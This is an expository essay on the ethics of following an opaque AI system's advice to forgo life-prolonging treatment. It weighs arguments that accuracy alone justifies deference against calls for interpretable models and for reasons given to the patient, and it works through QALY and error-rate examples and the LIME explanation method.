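# Whether a machine's advice to forgo life-prolonging treatment can be valid without reasons

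## How treatment is limited, and what machines contribute

Life-prolonging treatment postpones death. Examples include ventilation for a patient who cannot breathe unaided, dialysis for one whose kidneys have failed, and resuscitation for one whose heart has stopped. Chemotherapy can also prolong life in late-stage cancer when it will not cure the patient. Decisions to forgo such treatment are common. Doctors limit treatment for 10 to 12% of intensive care patients, according to Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022) in *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*. *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients* reports that up to 23% of intensive care patients worldwide die there, most of them after a decision to forgo treatment.

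Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used at several points in these decisions. Some systems estimate a patient's chance of dying within 90 days. Researchers have proposed others that would predict what an unconscious patient would have chosen, and a few systems recommend one course over another. Often nobody can explain how the system produced its output from the patient's record. Whether a doctor or a patient may properly act on such advice, when a death may result, depends a good deal on who had the right to decide before AI was involved.

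### Not starting and stopping

Doctors withhold a treatment when they do not start it, and withdraw it when they stop it after it has begun. The American Medical Association's *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022) says that the two may feel different but that there is no ethical difference between them, and *Burying our mistakes* reports the same view in British guidance.

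Wilkinson, Butcherine and Savulescu (2019), in *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test*, argue that if it is permissible for doctors to withhold a treatment, it is also permissible to withdraw it, other things being equal. Their example is Paula, born at 23 weeks with a 40% chance of survival and, if she survives, a 15 to 20% chance of severe neurological impairment. Her doctors would have withheld resuscitation at birth if her parents had wished it, but the parents had no time to think and asked for everything. A week later the odds are the same and the parents ask the doctors to stop, but the doctors refuse. Wilkinson and colleagues cannot see how a week in intensive care changes what is in Paula's interests. They call the doctors' reluctance withdrawal aversion and suspect it is a cognitive bias that keeps some patients on treatment too long and makes doctors slow to start treatment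 they fear they could not stop.

Lars Ursin thinks that stopping treatment is an act, while not starting it is an omission, and that by the time treatment is stopped, the patient has built plans around it and the doctor has taken on a responsibility. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that most legal systems class both as omissions, and that an unconscious patient on a ventilator has formed no plans because of it. They allow exceptions where other things are not equal, such as when removing an implanted pacemaker from an unwilling patient would require restraining and sedating him.

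A doctor could see no ethical difference between withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment and still find withdrawal harder to practise. Surveys of clinicians that seem to conflict have measured these two opinions separately. In *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment*, which concerned critically ill children, 89% of doctors agreed that there is no ethical difference. In *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon*, 75% of the specialists found withdrawal harder to practise.

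A clear advantage of waiting is that doctors can see how a patient responds to a week of treatment, which gives them information that no estimate on admission could. The American Medical Association therefore advises doctors to discuss a time-limited trial, in which treatment starts on the understanding that everyone will review it after an agreed period and may then stop it.

### Who decides

A patient with decision-making capacity may refuse any treatment, or have it stopped, even if she will die as a result and even if she is not terminally ill. Capacity means the ability to understand, reason and communicate about the particular decision. In a 1991 report that the American Medical Association still publishes with its guidance, the association's ethics council told doctors to judge capacity by how a patient reaches her decision, regardless of what she decides. Refusing dialysis, for example,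 may prompt an assessment but does not prove that she lacks capacity.

Someone who expects to lose capacity can leave an advance directive. A living will lists the treatments she would want or refuse in specified circumstances, and a durable power of attorney names a person to decide for her. Under the American Medical Association code, neither takes precedence over her present wishes while she has capacity.

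Most intensive care patients have no directive (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*), so the decision usually passes to a surrogate, often a relative. The surrogate should decide as the patient would have decided if able, a standard known as substituted judgment. A daughter may have heard her father say, after a friend's stroke, that he would never want to live like that, but the parents of a newborn have no such evidence. When there is no reasonable basis for working out what the patient would have chosen, the surrogate considers the patient's best interests, asking which outcome would do most for the patient's well-being. The 1991 report lists length of survival with and without the treatment, pain, incapacity, and the ability to interact with others as the factors to weigh. It also acknowledges that the surrogate's own outlook will affect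 the answer, and suggests asking whether most reasonable people would choose the same for themselves.

Patients and surrogates have a right to refuse treatment but no general right to receive whatever treatment they ask for, and a doctor may hold that a treatment is not worth giving. Dutch law permits doctors to withhold or withdraw treatment that the treating physician considers futile, according to *Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026); other jurisdictions require a committee's review or the surrogate's agreement.

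### Futility and rationing

Calling a treatment "futile" is nearly a technical finding, but only in a narrow class of cases. The *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy* cites a 2015 consensus in which five intensive care societies reserved "strictly futile" for treatment that cannot achieve even its physiological goal, such as an antibiotic against bacteria known to resist it. Most disputes concern treatment that would have some effect.

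Quantitative futility means that the chance of benefit is too low. Suppose doctors are transfusing a patient with a severe head injury and put his likelihood of death at 95%. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* mentions 90% and 95% as thresholds at which doctors might call further treatment futile. Evidence can improve the estimate, but deciding that 95% is high enough to stop means judging how much a one-in-twenty chance of life is worth, and people disagree about that. In the Japanese survey reported in *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, 41% of physicians and 34% of laypeople named no threshold, while 27.0% of laypeople but only 17.9% of physicians set theirs as low as 0 to 1%. A patient who would otherwise certainly die may reasonably want even a very small chance.

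Qualitative futility means that the result would be too poor even if the treatment worked. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient, who would remain unaware even if the operation succeeded. A doctor who calls the surgery futile has to believe that life in that state is not a benefit, which some families deny.

Rationing differs from futility, although doctors do not always keep the two separate. In rationing, the treatment would help the patient, and the reason to forgo it is its cost or someone else's need. *Medical futility and its challenges* makes the same distinction. Wilkinson and colleagues describe Theo, a six-month-old with a genetic disorder who is receiving a very expensive and scarce drug. A respiratory arrest then damages his brain, and he no longer meets the criteria for public funding. The drug might still prolong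 his life. If his doctors stop it, they do so because a health system has made a judgment of fairness about which children have the better claim. Prince and colleagues report that doctors sometimes tell families that treatment is futile when the real obstacle is expense. A family that hears this cannot dispute the actual reason.

### What a machine can supply

A prognosis is an estimate of what will happen. Prince and colleagues cite a model that predicted death within 30 days, 90 days and one year among patients on ventilators. These predictions bear directly on quantitative futility, but Prince and colleagues state that machine learning cannot itself set the threshold below which treatment stops being worthwhile.

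A predicted preference is an estimate of what a patient who has lost capacity would have chosen. Early preference predictors use demographic data about what similar people tend to want. Brian Earp and others have proposed a personalised version, still hypothetical, that would learn from material written by or about the patient. A predicted preference is also an estimate of a fact, although the fact concerns the patient's values.

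A recommendation favours one course over another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, for example, sorted cancer treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended". Prognosis alone cannot produce these categories, because somebody also has to judge which outcomes are better.

The discussion below uses an invented case from Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*. Alice has just learned that she has advanced cancer, and doctors give her months to live. She wants to be there for the birth of her granddaughter, who is due in about six months. Her physician, Bob, enters her details into an algorithm, which recommends palliative care (care aimed at comfort) over chemotherapy. Bob tells her that he cannot say why. His own clinical judgment favours chemotherapy, but he recommends palliative care because studies have shown that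 the algorithm's recommendations lead, on average, to better medical outcomes than doctors' unaided judgment.

The algorithm optimises for quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs. A QALY is a year of life multiplied by a weight for how good that year is, with full health at 1 and death at 0, so two years in a state weighted at 0.5 count as one QALY. Put some made-up numbers on Alice's options. With palliative care she would live four months at a weight of 0.8, and with chemotherapy seven months at a weight of 0.4:

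- palliative care: 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 quality-adjusted months
- chemotherapy: 7 × 0.4 = 2.8 quality-adjusted months

Alice is expected to live four months with palliative care or seven with chemotherapy, and the prognosis also covers how ill she would feel on each. These facts alone don't favour either treatment. Palliative care is better if the best treatment is the one that gives her the greater total well-being. But Alice cares more about being alive in the sixth month than about the total, and by that standard the same prognosis favours chemotherapy. Someone could therefore accept every medical fact in the calculation and still reject the advice.

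A real system makes the value premise easier to see. Thoral and colleagues asked 36 specialists and trainees at two Amsterdam hospitals whether to continue treatment, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it for each of 25 hypothetical intensive care patients. They then fitted a statistical model with twelve criteria to the answers. The model gives each option a score V, which is a constant plus the weighted criteria, with withdrawal fixed at zero. The predicted share of doctors choosing an option is exp(V) divided by the sum of exp(V) over all three. The screen shows this share, and in the published example the predicted share of intensive care doctors who would continue treatment is 9%.

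Strictly, that is a forecast of what colleagues would do, but a doctor alone with a hard case will probably read it as advice. It reflects the values of the 36 participants, which the published weights show. Moving a patient's age from 40 to 85 lowers the score for continuing by 5.55 (three steps of 1.85). Recording that the patient or family would most likely find the expected disability unacceptable lowers it by 3.28. The age gap between the youngest and oldest patients therefore counted for more than the patient's own values, and anyone who objects can point to the published weights.

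Nobody can do the same with Alice's algorithm, because it is a black box, meaning that even its makers cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Muralidharan and colleagues describe how this happens. Medical experts label the correct treatment in a large set of past cases, here the treatment that maximised QALYs, and the system builds its own function linking patient data to those labels. Its developers can test how often the outputs are right on new cases, but they do not know what the function is, or even whether it calculates QALYs. For all Bob can tell, the output might reflect a forecast that chemotherapy would not keep Alice alive until the birth, or a low weight on the extra months it would give her.

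### What "valid" can mean

Calling Bob's advice valid may mean that it is likely to be correct. The studies he mentions support this, but a recommendation can't be checked the way a prognosis can. A 90-day prognosis has proved right or wrong by day 91, although a doctor who withdraws treatment because of it may help make it come true. No later event shows whether a recommendation was right, so researchers can score it only against a standard that somebody chose, which in Alice's case was QALYs.

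"Valid" may also mean justified to the patient. Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish between reaching a decision that fits the patient's values, taking the further step of making the reasons for it available to her, and having good evidence that a belief is true. Palliative care might suit Alice best, but Bob still can't tell her how it relates to what she cares about.

Or it may mean that somebody answers for the advice. Prince and colleagues insist that doctors or courts keep final responsibility for such decisions, with AI as an aid. Bob gives the recommendation himself, but he has set aside his own judgment to do so. If Alice's family later asked him to defend it, he could only cite the algorithm's record, and it is not obvious whether that counts as answering for the advice.

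There are five positions on what Alice is owed. The first is that proven accuracy is enough, so Bob may rely on a system that reliably outperforms him. The second is that he should not act until he can be shown how the system reached its output. Muralidharan and colleagues use the case to argue for a third, that the advice must come with reasons Alice can test against her own values, whether or not the machine used those reasons. The fourth concerns patients who, unlike Alice, can no longer choose, and holds that an accurate prediction of the patient's own choice is sufficient authority to act. The fifth is that machines should not give advice at all. They may estimate how long Alice has to live, but a person has to judge what she should do with the time.

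## The view that proven accuracy is enough

Bob recommends palliative care because an algorithm that outperforms doctors recommended it. According to the first position, he needs no further reason. Holm (2023) calls this the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On this view, a clinician is justified in using a black-box system's output to make decisions if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that drugs and medical devices must pass. Holm rejects the view, but it has serious defenders.

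### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London made the best-known argument for this view in 2019. We expect experts to explain their advice because in some fields they can. A structural engineer knows why a bridge will bear a load and can work out what would happen if the span were longer. London thinks medicine is mostly not like this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and they have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled explanation of why it helps.

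Explanations have also led doctors astray. Surgeons once removed as much tissue as they could when treating breast cancer, on the theory that this made recurrence less likely, until clinical trials showed that it didn't. An equally plausible theory led oncologists to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a bone marrow transplant, which harmed them. London concludes that when causal knowledge is this patchy, carefully testing whether something works matters more than explaining why it should. Choosing a less accurate system because people can follow it leaves some patients undiagnosed or wrongly treated. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for that harm. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes his reasoning as a consistency argument that machine learning should meet the same standards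 of evidence as other medical interventions.

London would limit each system to the specific tasks researchers have tested it on, require a trial against standard care before doctors use it, and require continuing audits afterwards. Bob's studies are the right kind of evidence, but Bob would also have to know whether they included patients with Alice's cancer.

The comparison with drugs has a weakness here, because a drug that worked in a trial will usually work in the next hospital, and a model may not. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, review 34 papers and find no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. One paper they quote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during training, but in a Thai hospital with poor lighting, many of the images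 were ungradable. Another critic points out that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows which facts about the patient she relied on, and would hold back if the patient were unlike anyone in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with the model's training data in the same way. That comparison works for age or ethnicity, but it would not have helped with the lighting, because nobody had thought of lighting as a difference between patients.

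Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they take in new information, and the world changes too. They imagine a model that has learned to predict severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may overdiagnose these patients, and surgeons may remove tumours that would never have done any harm. Such overtreatment is hard to notice, and Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would expose it. London already asks for trials and repeated audits, so the example is a stronger objection to relying on a single validation than to his view.

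He also assumes that a more accurate system leads to better care. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretable systems against the charge of lethal prejudice. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen observes that people do not respond to an algorithm's output as they do to a colleague's advice. The effect of this difference would show up in a trial that measures what happens to patients, but not in a test of the software alone.

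### Reliability as a reason to believe

London's examples show that doctors do act without explanations. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use computational reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, to explain why doctors should believe an unexplained output. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can describe the process. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable.

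Durán and Jongsma's example is a black-box system that calculates chemotherapy doses. An oncologist is justified in believing that a dose is right because the system gets doses right most of the time. A run of correct doses could be luck, so they also give a comparative definition: the next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable one whose first results happened to be good. To tell a reliable system from a lucky one, they look to four indicators:

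- verification and validation, which compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result reflects the core of the model or some accident of how its developers built it;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- expert knowledge, meaning the judgment of the people who build, test and use such systems.

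None of these requires looking inside the algorithm, and Durán and Jongsma doubt that doing so would settle much. Developers who want to explain a black box often build a second, simpler model to show what the first supposedly relied on. If the second model is also opaque, people need a reason to believe its output too.

Durán and Jongsma are not entirely consistent about this. Elsewhere in the same paper, they call transparency necessary but not sufficient for establishing reliability, and Véliz and colleagues ask how that fits with the rest of the paper. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma present their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency, and add that the list of indicators is open-ended and that trust comes in degrees.

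Defenders of this view count accuracy as only part of reliability. *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025), the fullest recent statement of the theory, sorts the indicators of reliability into technical performance, the use of sound scientific concepts, and scrutiny by the communities concerned. Durán illustrates the need for all three with a neural network that the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to classify people as criminals or non-criminals from identity photographs. It was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still denies that anyone should believe a man is a criminal because the network classified him as one. Criminality depends on laws and social conditions, and a face contains no information about either.

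Durán and Jongsma also say that justified belief in a system's output is necessary but not sufficient for a doctor to act on it, since treatment decisions depend on risks and values too. On their account, Bob may believe a reliable system's findings about Alice's cancer, but he and Alice would still have to deliberate about what to do.

### Whether doctors' own reasons are any better

Bob favours chemotherapy and could tell Alice why, but he may have reached that view on a hunch and put the reasons together afterwards. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque in this way. They worry that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society on experiments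 by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues that support this concern. The researchers think people tolerate unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand them.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill divides the argument into two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to demand that AI be more transparent. Hill accepts the first for the sake of argument but rejects the second. He argues that the processes people cannot see in one another are fairly stable, similar from person to person, and fairly safe. AI systems, he argues, differ in their data and goals and change quickly, so their hidden processes may go wrong in unexpected ways. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a higher standard for algorithms in certain situations.

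Hill's main example, an AI that destroys humanity, is far removed from an oncology clinic. His worry that algorithms will discriminate in new and better-hidden ways does apply to medicine. His claim about uniformity applies less well, because doctors vary a great deal on the judgment at issue. In the Japanese survey of views on futility, some physicians set a threshold close to zero and many would not name one. A patient may not know which view her own doctor holds.

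Even if the double-standard argument works, it shows only that Bob and the algorithm deserve similar treatment. Evidence that doctors invent their reasons could equally justify asking more of doctors. The argument also doesn't settle whether Alice should follow Bob or the algorithm when they disagree. On the view that proven accuracy is enough, that depends on their records of accuracy.

### Accuracy where doctor and system disagree

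*Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) explains that a reliabilist cares about accuracy because, if you believe a model's outputs, your chance of being right equals the model's accuracy over the relevant set of situations. In Bob's case, that set is narrower than it appears.

In an invented group of 1,000 patients, each should either continue or stop a life-prolonging treatment, and we assume for now that one answer is correct in each case. The doctor and the system agree on 850 patients and are right in 750 of those cases. They disagree on the other 150, where the system is right in 100 cases and the doctor in 50.

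- system: 750 + 100 = 850 correct, or 85%
- doctor: 750 + 50 = 800 correct, or 80%

If the doctor always defers, nothing changes for the 850. Among the 150 patients, 100 get correct advice they would otherwise have missed, and 50 lose the correct advice their doctor would have given them. The net gain is 50 correct decisions.

Bob disagrees with the algorithm, so Alice belongs with the 150. If her case is typical of them, the chance that the system is right about her is 100 in 150, or 67%. The 85% average includes 850 patients for whom deferring made no difference.

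The two overall scores don't determine the 67%. The system would still score 85% and the doctor 80% if they disagreed on only 50 of the 1,000 patients and the system was right every time. The scores would also be the same if the system and the doctor agreed on 650 patients, were right about all of them, and disagreed on 350, with the system right about 200. Deferring to the system yields a net gain of 50 correct decisions in both cases, but it replaces a correct decision with a wrong one for 150 patients in the second case and for none in the first. A hospital deciding whether its doctors should defer therefore needs a study that reports the disagreements separately.

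Ideally, Bob would defer in the 100 cases and hold out in the 50. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) use "complementarity" to mean that a person and an AI system do better together than either does alone. They cite a meta-analysis of more than 100 studies in which human-AI teams often beat people working alone but did not, on average, beat the better of the two partners. On prediction tasks, the teams did worse than the better partner. This helps the case for simply deferring to a more accurate system. Explanations did not reliably improve the teams' performance in those studies, although *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate. If that is right, someone who cares only about accuracy has a reason to want explanations.

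So far every mistake has counted the same. Suppose that in all 150 disagreements the system recommends stopping and the doctor would continue, much as the algorithm advised against chemotherapy for Alice. Deferring then produces 50 wrong stops, and following the doctor produces 100 wrong continuations. The better policy depends on how much worse a wrong stop is:

| A wrong stop counts as | Cost of deferring | Cost of following the doctor |
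|---|---|---|
| 1 wrong continuation | 50 | 100 |
| 2 wrong continuations | 100 | 100 |
| 3 wrong continuations | 150 | 100 |

Let *p* be the chance that the system is right when it recommends stopping treatment against the doctor's judgment, and let a wrong stop be *w* times as bad as a wrong continuation. The expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *w* from deferring to the system and *p* from following the doctor. Deferring to the system is better only when *p* is greater than *w*/(1 + *w*). If a wrong stop is three times as bad, the system has to be right in more than 75% of these disagreements, and if it is nine times as bad, in more than 90%.

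When the system recommends continuing treatment and the doctor would stop, deferring to the system produces, with the same numbers, 50 wrong continuations instead of 100 wrong stops. The worse a wrong stop is, the stronger the case for deferring in these cases. A hospital could sensibly tell its doctors to follow the system's advice to continue, but require the system to be much more accurate before they follow its advice to stop.

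No accuracy study can determine *w*, the relative weight of wrongly stopping and wrongly continuing treatment. Wrongly stopping may be fatal, while doctors who have wrongly continued a treatment can stop it later. But wrongly continuing may mean weeks on a ventilator that the patient would have refused, and some people would consider that the worse mistake. Ferrario and colleagues list an acceptable trade-off between kinds of error as one mark of a reliable process, but somebody still has to decide which trade-off is acceptable.

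### What a recommendation is accurate about

The arithmetic was based on the assumption that there is one correct answer for each patient. Holm objects that reasoning about what to do always includes premises about what matters to the patient. In Holm's example, a patient called Hannah might reject a treatment because it would end an activity that makes her life worth living, or because her religion forbids it. Statistics alone cannot determine the right decision for her, however accurate the system is.

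Durán and Jongsma make much the same point about a system that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Doctors can accept that the prediction is correct and still disagree about treatment. To be safe, some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

Developers can get round this by choosing a standard and scoring recommendations against it, as the makers of Alice's algorithm did with QALYs. The score then measures agreement with that standard. Suppose that the system was right by QALYs in the 100 disagreements it got right, but that 30 of those patients, like Alice, care more about reaching a particular date, so the doctor's answer was better for them. The system is now right about 70 of the 150 patients and the doctor about 80. Deferring to the system therefore gives 10 fewer correct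 decisions than following the doctor, even though the system's outputs have not changed. Wu and Zhang's network had a similar fault, since it matched its labels well but the labels did not mean what its users needed them to mean.

A black box makes the fault harder to find. Véliz and colleagues describe a patient and a clinician who receive an unexplained recommendation for chemotherapy. The recommendation may reflect judgments about how much pain is tolerable or how much a longer life is worth, but neither of them can find out whether it does. Véliz and colleagues think this can undermine informed consent.

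Durán and Jongsma argued that offering only one option threatens patients' autonomy, and that opacity does not. They propose that the system rank several suitable treatments and list their risks and side effects, so that doctor and patient can discuss what each would mean. That would help Alice, mainly by letting her read the risks and ignore the ranking. In their response to critics, they accept that how much weight a black box should have in treatment decisions is still an open question.

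A defender of the Validation View could propose better trials that score a recommendation by whether the patient got what she had said she wanted. To guide Alice, a system tested this way would need her goal as an input. It would then be making a prognosis by estimating her chance of living until the birth under each treatment.

### Prognosis without reasons

Suppose Bob's algorithm gave him only two figures (again invented): a 25% chance that Alice will be alive in six months with palliative care, and a 55% chance with chemotherapy. He cannot say where they come from. Alice can still use them to decide for herself whether the better chance of meeting her granddaughter is worth feeling more ill. Véliz and colleagues warn that even a diagnosis may contain assumptions about what a normal body is. That concern also applies to a forecast of "good recovery", but very little to a forecast of death.

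London's argument is strongest here, provided the figures meet some conditions. About a quarter of the patients given a 25% chance of being alive at six months should be alive then, and this should also hold among patients whose doctors expected something else. The system should report the probability itself, because reporting only "will survive" or "will die" would require its developers to choose a cut-off, and so to decide which mistake was worse.

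The figures must also describe what each treatment would do, which is difficult. Researchers once trained a model on pneumonia patients and found that it ranked people with asthma as less likely to die than others. Hospitals had been sending asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive. London thinks the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, but that it would be a mistake to use it to decide who needs intensive care. Alice's forecast could mislead her in the same way. If most patients like her received palliative care, their records show how long people live with palliative care but very little about how long they would live with chemotherapy. Trials that compare the treatments can supply that evidence, though a forecast becomes harder to check once doctors stop treatment because of it.

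Recent defenders mostly hold a view close to this narrower one. Blackman and Veerapen find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but they accept unexplained output as one consideration among others, and they object that critics treat any use of AI as exclusive reliance on it. Ferrario and colleagues confine their account to prediction. They hold that a patient is justified in accepting a prediction made jointly by a doctor and an AI system if and only if the way the two work together is reliable. They count accuracy, monitoring and accountability as evidence of that reliability.

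If the figures met these conditions, Bob could tell Alice her chances under each treatment even if he couldn't explain them. To recommend palliative care, he would also have to judge how much comfort is worth a lower chance of seeing the birth, and he can't learn from a record of accurate forecasts how Alice would judge that.

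## The view that the system must show how it reached its advice

Some critics hold that, however accurate the algorithm has proved, Bob should not act on its recommendation of palliative care for Alice until he has an explanation of how it reached that recommendation from her record. An explanation differs from a justification, which would give reasons why palliative care is right for Alice, whether or not the algorithm relied on them.

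Developers can explain a system's advice by building a model simple enough for people to read, or by building a second model that describes what a black box does. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks only readable models are acceptable when the stakes are high.

### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model interpretable when its developers have restricted its form so that people can use it or so that it respects what they know about the field. For tables of patient data this usually means few terms, since people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Doctors already use hundreds of scoring systems of this kind, in which they add up points for a handful of facts. Software can now find such models in data by minimising

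share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of terms

If λ is 0.01, a further term earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point.

Rudin's central claim is that readable models are usually as accurate as unreadable ones, or nearly so, when the data consist of meaningful variables. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 inputs. A list of three rules about age, sex and past offences did about as well on data from Broward County, Florida. When she worked on predicting electrical faults in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped far more, because it let her team find and correct errors in the data.

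She also offers a reason to expect this elsewhere. A finite dataset rarely singles out one best model, because many quite different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls these models a Rashomon set, and argues that a large enough set probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for Alice's cancer.

Rudin and London disagree less than their titles suggest. London objects to giving up accuracy for interpretability because the lost accuracy harms patients. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and London's objection doesn't apply in those cases. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box must report how accurate interpretable models were on the same task. Their remaining disagreement is mostly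 a factual one about how often accuracy suffers, which developers could test for each system. Bob's studies compared the algorithm with doctors, but he would also need to compare it with the best interpretable model anyone could build.

*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* rejects Rudin's optimism, arguing that readable methods cannot adequately model many real problems. It cites Watson and colleagues' argument that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best health outcomes on average, even if it is opaque. *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* sides with Rudin, and attributes the popularity of black boxes partly to the money already invested in them and how easy they are to build. Rudin's own evidence is strongest for well-organized tables of data. For images, she relies on neural networks that compare parts of a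 picture with examples learned in training, and reports that these have so far been about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from. Matching the accuracy of black boxes is harder for a patient record that mixes scans with years of free text.

Another problem is that, as *No silver bullet* points out, nobody has rigorously defined what makes a model interpretable. A decision tree with 200 conditions, for example, is readable in principle, but no doctor will read it at a bedside.

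Two of Rudin's other arguments would matter to Bob even if the black box were somewhat more accurate. The first is that doctors often know things that are not in the database. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, so judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. Bob knows about the granddaughter. If he could see that the algorithm had no entry for Alice's goal, he would know to allow for it himself, and if he could see how much weight the algorithm put on extra months of life, he would have some idea how much to allow. The second argument is about data entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A score with five entries has a 5% chance, and a doctor can check all five.

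### Explanations added afterwards

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a widely used method for describing a black box from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Suppose Alice's algorithm gives palliative care a score of 0.80. Bob's hospital could apply LIME as follows:

1. Rewrite her record as a list of plain features that can be present or absent, such as "cancer has spread to the liver", "recent weight loss" and "walks unaided".
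2. Make thousands of altered copies of Alice, each with a random selection of these features switched off.
3. Run every copy through the black box and record the score for palliative care.
4. Give each copy a weight of exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is its distance from the real Alice and σ sets how fast the weight falls. A copy at distance σ gets a weight of 0.37, and one twice as far away gets 0.02.
5. Fit a simple weighted sum of a few features to the recorded scores, so that errors on close copies count most.

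LIME fits a simple model *g* by minimising the sum of π × (*f* − *g*)² over all the copies, where *f* is the black box's score and π is the weight from step 4. This requires no access to the black box's inner workings. The result might be +0.30 for spread to the liver, +0.15 for weight loss and −0.10 for walking unaided.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple models of product reviews, where they knew which words each model used, and LIME identified more than 90% of those words. They also deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw LIME's explanations and 3 did afterwards. LIME can evidently help trained people catch a model that relies on something obviously irrelevant, but this does not show that doctors would catch bad advice.

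Bob needs something more exact, because he wants to tell Alice why the algorithm recommended palliative care for her. The random copies make this difficult. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that each run draws a new sample, so the simple model learns from different data and two runs can conflict. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes this problem with pathology reports. With the default 5,000 altered copies, the explanation for the same report changed from run to run. It took about 50,000 copies to stabilize, which meant waiting minutes instead of seconds. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) ran LIME 20 times on each example because of this variation.

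A hospital with enough computing power can make LIME explanations consistent, but they may still be wrong, because a weighted sum is a poor description of a black box whose output is strongly nonlinear for cases similar to the patient's. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) treats stability and fidelity as separate problems, and adds that when explanations vary, a reader can't tell whether the fault lies in the explanation or in the model.

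A worked case in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) shows how little a doctor may be able to check. The model had given a patient a low risk of heart disease. The explanation method LIME attributed −0.13 to the absence of chest pain during exercise, −0.02 to the type of chest pain and +0.19 to a feature of the heart tracing. The total, +0.04, points towards higher risk. According to the guide, LIME's contributions do not sum to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so a doctor cannot use the total to tell whether the explanation has left something out.

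Rudin's objection also applies to other explanations added to a black box. If an added explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation instead. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. Even where its outputs match, it may calculate them differently. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS may not depend on race except through those correlations. She would call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

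She also argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people can't trust the explanations and so can't trust the black box either. But distrusting the explanations isn't enough reason to distrust the black box. Bob trusts the algorithm because of its record in trials, and a bad explanation doesn't change that record. He just shouldn't present the explanation to Alice as the reason for the advice.

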